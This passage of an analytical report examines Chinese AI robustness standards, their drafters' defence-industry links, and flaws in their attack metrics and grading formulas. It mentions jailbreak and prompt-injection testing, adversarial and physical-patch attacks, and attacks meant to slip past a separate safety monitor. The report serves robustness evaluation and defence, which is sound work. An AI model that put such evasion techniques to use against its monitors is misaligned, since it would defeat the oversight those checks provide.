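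In the example, the assessor asks prohibited questions and counts the answers, but the annex describes no attempts to get past the model's refusals by rewriting prompts, disguising requests or asking repeatedly. Elsewhere, the standard does require tests with prompt injection and with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's rules, but the results do not count towards the example's score. A model could therefore refuse 96 per cent of plain questions, comply with most jailbreaks, and still receive the same total of 95.5.

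Under the annex, the algorithm's developers do the testing during development and invite a third party to test at release. The standard does not require that third party to be independent of the bodies that drafted it, so CETC's 30th institute could presumably apply its own grading scheme to another company's model.

### Stated reasons and evidence of military use

In the drafting note, the 30th institute and its partners give civilian reasons for the standard and do not mention weapons or the armed forces. They wanted a systematic framework to make AI algorithms secure, reliable and controllable, and clear methods for developers and users. They expected it to reduce bias and security flaws, encourage wider use of AI and support the digital economy. They also say the standard would help organisations meet their duties under China's Cybersecurity Law and Data Security Law.

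It also gives no reason for the figures of 30, 10 and 5 per cent. The section on technical justification and effects refers to the national standards and the expected benefits, but reports no trial on a real model. The drafters wrote that no major issues needed explanation, but a trial would probably have exposed the extraction problem quickly, since any accurate classifier would have received a poor grade.

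The figures are only examples. Under the standard, assessors should set thresholds for each application according to the user's needs or expert knowledge. A military buyer could demand an attack success rate below 1 per cent, fix the budget and drop the extraction measure. This flexibility addresses part of the criticism, but it leaves "strict under T/CSAS 0030-2025" without a fixed meaning, so a supplier who uses the phrase should state the thresholds.

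The standard may mention military use simply because a four-level risk scale needs an example for its top level, and national security is an obvious one. The lack of any requirement specific to a weapon, a battlefield sensor or a military network favours this explanation. The mention could also mean that the 30th institute considers civilian robustness measures suitable for military algorithms, which is more plausible for a defence institute than it would be for a bank or a car maker.

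No public source yet shows anyone using the standard in a weapons test. The standard is voluntary, so its "strict level" does not bind military buyers. A military tender, a test report or a GJB standard that cited T/CSAS 0030-2025 would be far better evidence of military use, provided it also showed whether the buyer had adopted only the indicators or the whole procedure.

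## Robustness in standards drafted by ordnance, shipbuilding and aviation institutes

The Sichuan standard names military use, but only four bodies drafted it. A much wider part of the defence industry worked on T/CICC 35012-2025, *Technical requirements for reliability of complex intelligent systems*. The Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC), a learned society, issued this voluntary group standard on 12 September 2025, with immediate effect. Apart from the names of its drafters, the text does not mention weapons or the armed forces. It covers "complex intelligent systems", which use machine learning to perceive, decide and act in open and uncertain surroundings. Self-driving cars and armed drones both fit that description.

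Two companion CICC standards followed on 20 November 2025. T/CICC 35018-2025, *Technical requirements for functional safety of complex intelligent systems*, covers avoiding harm when a system fails. T/CICC 35019-2025, *Technical requirements for testability of complex intelligent systems*, covers how easily and thoroughly someone can test a system. Yang Shunkun is listed first among the individual drafters of all three standards.

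### The drafters

| | Reliability (17 bodies) | Functional safety (9) | Testability (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beihang University and its institutes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordnance industry's software engineering and evaluation centre | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China State Shipbuilding Corporation | Two institutes | One | One |
| Aviation institutes | Two | Two | One |
| CETC | 10th institute | Information science academy | Information science academy |
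| Civilian bodies | Several | None apart from Beihang's group | An acoustics institute and a Beijing company |

The China Electric Power Research Institute, China Agricultural University, an airline maintenance company and Britain's University of Warwick worked on the reliability standard but not on the other two. As with GB/T 42888, the drafting list does not show what each body contributed.

The ordnance centre belongs to the arms industry and, judging by its name, evaluates software. It is on all three lists, which makes it a regular drafter but does not show that it sells robustness tests.

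### What they took from civilian standards

The three standards cite civilian documents both as normative references, which become part of their requirements, and in bibliographies, which bind nobody.

| Document | Reliability | Functional safety | Testability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB/T 41867-2022, AI terms | Normative | Not cited | Not cited |
| GB/T 42018-2022, computing resources | Normative | Normative | Normative |
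| GB/T 45958-2025, security of AI computing platforms | Normative | Normative | Not cited |
| GB/T 45654-2025, generative AI services | Not cited | Normative | Not cited |
| GB/T 45288.2-2025, large models | Not cited | Not cited | Normative |
| GB/T 45225-2025, deep learning algorithms | Bibliography | Not cited | Bibliography |
| GB/T 42888-2023, security of machine learning algorithms | Not cited | Not cited | Not cited |
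| GJB/Z 102, software reliability and safety | Not cited | Bibliography | Not cited |

Most of the normative references supply only terms. CICC's reliability standard takes a definition of an AI platform, marked as modified, from GB/T 45958-2025, TC260's security framework for AI computing platforms (the hardware and software on which models run). The reliability standard's requirements for platforms include automatic fault recovery, limits on memory use and a tested way to return to an earlier version, but none of them cites TC260's framework. The functional safety standard also adopts the terms of its four normative references and does not cite them again.

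The testability standard's reference to GB/T 45288.2 is less clear. Its drafters give that number the title of Part 1, "general requirements", and elsewhere take a definition from Part 1, so they may have meant Part 1. The bibliography lists the number twice, once with the title of Part 1 and once with its own. Suppliers who must comply with the testability standard should therefore ask which part applies.

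None of the three mentions GB/T 42888. Beihang helped draft both GB/T 42888 and GB/T 45225, but the reliability engineers who led the CICC work may have had little contact with the colleagues who worked on those standards, or may have thought GB/T 42888 too focused on online services to be useful.

The reliability standard's bibliography also lists AIOSS-01-2018, the older specification with almost the same title as GB/T 45225. Neither entry gives the source of any indicator or test.

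### Robustness as one part of reliability

CICC defines an intelligent system's reliability as its ability to keep its performance within an acceptable range, for a stated time and in a stated environment, when the data drift, a component fails or someone deliberately interferes. Under this definition, which is adapted from the national vocabulary, a successful attack is a failure of reliability. A model's reliability includes robustness, generalisation to new data, interpretability and calibration, which is how closely the model's confidence matches how often it is right.

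The standard then adds its own definition of adversarial robustness as the ability to maintain performance and stay within safety thresholds under attacks that are limited by a norm or physically realisable. A norm measures the size of a change, and the cap of 8 steps per pixel value in the traffic-sign example is one such limit. Physically realisable attacks use changes that someone could make to real objects. Li and colleagues' 2022 review describes one case, in which the company RealAI printed an altered picture of a face, stuck it to a pair of glasses and unlocked 19 models of phone. Unlike the Sichuan association's definition, this one clearly covers a printed patch on a stop sign.

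The three standards differ on these terms, even though the same person is listed first among the drafters of each. In the functional safety standard, CICC defines robustness to include resistance to attack, gives no source, and does not define adversarial robustness separately. The testability standard defines an adversarial example but not robustness. A test report that refers to "robustness as defined by CICC" therefore needs to name the standard.

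The standard places robustness under reliability, alongside measures that engineers also use for pumps and radios. One is the mean time between failures, which is the hours of operation divided by the number of failures. A driver-assistance system that fails 4 times in 2,000 hours has a mean of 500 hours. The printed formula also multiplies by 100 per cent, which doesn't change the result unless it is entered as 100. The standard has a separate version that counts only failures caused by the model.

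Mean time between failures works well when failures occur at a fairly steady rate, but an attacker can change that rate. Suppose the car is driven for two hours a day and somebody puts a misleading sticker on one stop sign along its route. If the model misreads that sign on every trip, the mean time between failures drops from 500 hours to about 2, even though the model has not changed. A laboratory cannot predict how often attackers will appear, so it should report resistance to attack separately.

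The same difficulty affects backup models. For critical tasks, CICC requires redundant or different models, for example two types of network whose answers the system combines by voting. An altered picture that fools one model often fools others trained for the same task, so the models do not fail independently under attack. If they did, and three models each misread 5 per cent of signs, at least two would be wrong on only about 0.7 per cent of signs. The standard includes methods for finding common causes of failure, and an assessor should apply them here by attacking the voting system as a whole instead of each model in turn.

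### Four robustness indicators

Clause 7.3.4 of the reliability standard gives formulas for four indicators:

- robust accuracy, the share of inputs the model gets right under one fixed condition, such as one type of noise or one attack;
- mean robust accuracy, the average of these shares over all the conditions tested;
- the pass-all rate, the share of inputs the model gets right under every condition;
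- the stability drop, ordinary accuracy minus mean robust accuracy.

Suppose a laboratory tests the traffic-sign model on 1,000 photographs. It classifies 920 correctly before any change, 900 with added noise, 880 in simulated fog and 690 under PGD, the repeated gradient attack. Its mean robust accuracy is

(90 + 88 + 69) ÷ 3 ≈ 82.3 per cent,

and its stability drop is 9.7 percentage points. The pass-all rate depends on whether the failures fall on the same photographs. It cannot exceed 69 per cent and could be as low as 47.

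The laboratory can raise the mean by adding easy conditions. With three more mild changes, each leaving 91 per cent accuracy, the mean becomes 86.7 per cent and the stability drop shrinks to 5.3 points, though the model is no better. Adding conditions can only lower the pass-all rate or leave it unchanged, so that rate is much harder to inflate. It also better reflects what an attacker could achieve.

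In its clause on training models to resist attacks, the CICC standard nevertheless bases final acceptance on the average over several attacks. A model might have 82 per cent accuracy under the single-step FGSM, 85 per cent under an attack transferred from a substitute model and 58 per cent under PGD. The average is 75 per cent, so the model would meet a 70 per cent requirement, although an attacker with the model files would use PGD. A buyer can avoid this by requiring a minimum pass-all rate or a minimum accuracy under the worst attack.

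None of the four matches either of the GB/T 45225 robustness indicators that are public through the Sichuan standard, which are the degree of model extraction and the average number of queries. CICC's clauses on testing and evaluation mention model theft and query limits but give no formula for either. Robust accuracy and related measures may still appear in GB/T 45225 in some form, so a comparison of the two standards would best start with clause 4 of the national one.

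### Eighteen types of test

Clause 11 describes 18 types of test, which fall into groups according to what the tester changes.

| What changes | Tests |
|---|---|
| Conditions and ordinary inputs | Extreme values, rare events, shifts in the data |
| Inputs altered by an attacker | White-box gradient attacks, attacks through a substitute model, attacks that use only labels, physical patches |
| Sensor readings | False signals, in simulation or on a closed site |
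| Input format | Corrupted files and fields, generated messages that break the rules of meaning |
| The model or its training | Removed layers, disturbed connections, noise in the parameters, changed training settings |

The remaining tests check confidence scores, work through known ways a system can fail, or search for inputs that activate rarely used parts of the network.

The standard avoids one weakness of the Sichuan procedure by having the tester first state, for a test with adversarial examples, what the attacker knows, how to measure the change, the perturbation budget and the number of attack steps. CICC sets no values for these, so two laboratories can still choose different budgets, but readers of their reports should be able to see the difference.

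Clause 12.3 covers verification. The tester tries to prove that no perturbation within a certain distance of an input changes the answer, or to find a counterexample, and also plots accuracy against the largest perturbation allowed. Clause 13.3 covers evaluation with several attacks under the same settings. It calls for robust accuracy, attack success rate and average perturbation, with separate success rates for attacks that use a substitute model and for attacks under a query limit.

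The standard gives no formula for the attack success rate, so the laboratory still has to state which denominator it used. The standard also calls for a defence's detection rate for adversarial examples and its false alarm rate. Even a low false alarm rate matters, because a detector that wrongly flags 2 per cent of ordinary pictures would raise 720 false alarms an hour on a camera that takes ten pictures a second.

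Some of the wording could make the result of a weak attack look conclusive. CICC describes testing with FGSM as a quick way to find a basic lower limit of robustness, and the functional safety standard also uses "lower limit" for attack tests. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on robustness, and establishing a lower limit requires a proof.

The attack tests may also be optional. The standard's requirements for models use the Chinese word for "shall" for tests with noise, missing data and abnormal inputs, but the clauses on attack tests open with 可采用, "may use". A supplier could therefore claim to follow the standard after testing only for accidental disturbances. A buyer who wants an attack test should write clauses 11.2 and 13.3 into the contract as requirements.

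### Functional safety and the smallest successful attack

The functional safety standard draws heavily on the car industry. Its bibliography includes Chinese and international standards for road vehicles, and one of its indicators is the time a human driver needs to take over. The bibliography also lists a NASA software standard and a medical device standard. GJB/Z 102, on designing reliable and safe software, is the only military document that any of the three standards cites.

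For resistance to attack, CICC uses the minimum adversarial perturbation, the smallest change that makes the model alter its answer. If f is the model, x the input and δ the change, the indicator is

the smallest ‖δ‖ for which f(x + δ) ≠ f(x),

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change under the chosen norm. A larger value means a more robust model.

Li and colleagues explain that there is no known fast, general way to calculate the smallest change exactly for a neural network, so researchers look for upper and lower limits instead. If an attack succeeds with a change of 6 steps per pixel value, and a proof shows that no change of up to 3 steps can succeed, the true minimum is above 3 and no higher than 6. If a laboratory reports 6 as the minimum, that figure depends on the quality of its attack as well as the robustness of the model.

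The formula also compares the model's new answer with its old one, not with the correct label. If the model misreads a stop sign as a speed limit sign and a small change makes it answer "stop", this counts as a successful attack. The laboratory can avoid this by using only photographs that the model classified correctly before the change. It also has to choose how to combine results. If one photograph needs a change of 2 steps and another needs 20, the average is 11, but an attacker who can choose the photograph needs only 2.

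The standard emphasises attack quality more than most of the civilian texts do. Reviewers must check that the tester used strong attack algorithms that experts currently recognise, and that a model's performance measures are valid stand-ins for the safety of the whole system. The second check is hard because the system measures include the hourly rate of dangerous failures caused by random hardware faults, and no formula connects that rate to the smallest successful attack.

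One of the safeguards is a simple monitor, separate from the AI model, that rejects unsafe outputs and switches to a cautious fallback. Designers can analyse such a monitor far more thoroughly than a large network. But if the model misreads a stop sign and keeps driving at 50 kilometres an hour, the monitor can catch the error only if it has other evidence of the junction, such as a map, because that speed would be safe on an open road. Assessors should therefore test the monitor with attacks that leave the model's output plausible.

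### Testability is not robustness

CICC's testability standard measures only how well a system can be tested. It covers nine properties, such as how much of the system's inner state a tester can see and whether a test gives the same result twice. The assessor combines the scores into an index from 0 to 1 and converts it to a grade from A to E. An A requires at least 0.90, and anything below 0.60 is an E. A traffic-sign model could earn an A because the laboratory can attack it in many ways and record every result, even if all the attacks succeed. A buyer could mistake these grades for the Sichuan standard's levels, which are based on the results of attacks.

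Attack strategy coverage, one of the indicators behind the index, is the number of attack methods the tester ran divided by the number planned. A laboratory that plans two weak attacks and runs both therefore scores 100 per cent, while one that plans ten and runs nine scores 90 per cent. The figure is useful for checking whether a laboratory finished its work, but only if the client agreed to the list of attacks beforehand.

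The scaling formula causes another problem. For an indicator x where higher is better, the score is

(x − min x) ÷ (max x − min x),

but the standard does not specify the set over which to take the minimum and maximum. If the assessor uses the systems under comparison, two systems with coverage of 98 and 99 per cent score 0 and 1. If there is only one system, the formula divides by zero. Using the fixed limits of 0 and 100 per cent would give scores of 0.98 and 0.99, which is much more sensible. The expert weights add further room for choice, since the standard lets them vary from system to system.

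The standard's instructions for individual tests are more useful than the grade. For attacks, the laboratory records the strength and success rate and keeps the altered samples and software settings so that others can repeat the test. For noise, blur and weather, it reports how much performance drops at each severity level and in the worst case. For language models, it records how often injected instructions make the model leak data or use a tool wrongly. The laboratory also compares robustness before and after developers compress a model, which matters for cameras and vehicles because they often run compressed versions.

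### A military university's review

Li and colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology, a military university, published a review of the same problem in 2022. Its abstract mentions finance, self-driving cars and medical diagnosis, and China's national science foundation and a Hunan provincial programme funded the work. The team gathered 35 indicators from published research and concluded that the field still had no uniform way to evaluate adversarial robustness.

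They set three rules for a sound evaluation. Testers should vary an attack's settings instead of relying on the defaults, report accuracy on ordinary inputs, and choose between worst-case and average results depending on what the evaluation is for. All three fit well with the CICC standards, which include accuracy on ordinary inputs and provide both a pass-all rate and a mean. But the resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because researchers in many countries give similar advice.

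The review and the CICC testability standard differ on one indicator, neuron coverage, which is the share of a network's units that the test inputs activate above a set level. CICC uses it, but Li and colleagues report an experiment in which it could not distinguish ordinary inputs from adversarial ones. They give three refined versions of it the lowest of four ratings for relevance to adversarial robustness. They still see coverage as a sign of how far to trust an evaluation. On their view, a high figure under the CICC standard would be some evidence that the test was thorough but almost no evidence that the model resists attack.

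The review provides little evidence about whether military researchers have adopted civilian standards, because the team finished revising it on 11 August 2022, two months before the government issued GB/T 41867 and a year before GB/T 42888. Of the robustness documents discussed here, the team could have cited only the 2018 specifications in final form. Later work from the same university would be much better evidence.

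### A shared base or parallel systems

The defence and civilian sectors may share a common base of civilian standards, to which defence institutes add military requirements. Alternatively, the defence industry may have its own system, which shares little with the civilian one except vocabulary.

There is some evidence that these standards share a technical base with civilian work. The reliability standard takes terms from civilian standards and lists GB/T 45225 as background. For tests in changing weather, it suggests CARLA, AirSim and Gazebo, simulators that civilian researchers use for cars, drones and robots. The attacks, from FGSM to AutoAttack, are the same ones civilian laboratories run. The functional safety standard includes TC260's requirements for public chatbots as a normative reference.

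The CICC drafters' supposedly military additions come mostly from reliability engineering: failure rates, fault trees, backup systems and planned recovery. Airlines and power companies need these as much as armies do, which may be why an airline maintenance company and a power research institute joined the drafting. Self-driving cars also have to cope with false sensor signals and lost communications, the additions that sound more military. Any specifically military requirements for robustness are in other documents.

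Treating CICC and civilian standards as parallel systems better explains the missing procedures. No CICC standard cites GB/T 42888, none makes GB/T 45225 a normative reference, and none identifies a civilian standard as the source of its robustness indicators. Even the vocabulary is only partly shared, since the functional safety and testability standards do not cite the national AI vocabulary. The two sectors do share people and institutions, however, including Beihang.

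A third explanation fits these texts better than either. It is that defence institutes and civilian committees each write their own standards from the same published research on attacks. This would explain why the attacks match but the indicators, definitions and clause structures differ. Under this explanation, the CICC drafters adopted some civilian terms but no complete civilian test procedure, and any overlap in metrics could have come from the research literature.

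Military practice could still differ from what these voluntary standards suggest. GJB/Z 102 is a military document that influenced, or at least informed, a group standard, so it isn't evidence that civilian standards influence military ones. A GJB standard that used GB/T 45225 to calculate robust accuracy would suggest that military and civilian testing share a base, while one with its own attacks, budgets and pass marks would suggest separate systems. Many GJB standards are not public, so tenders and test contracts are more promising evidence, because a buyer who wants a particular test has to name it.
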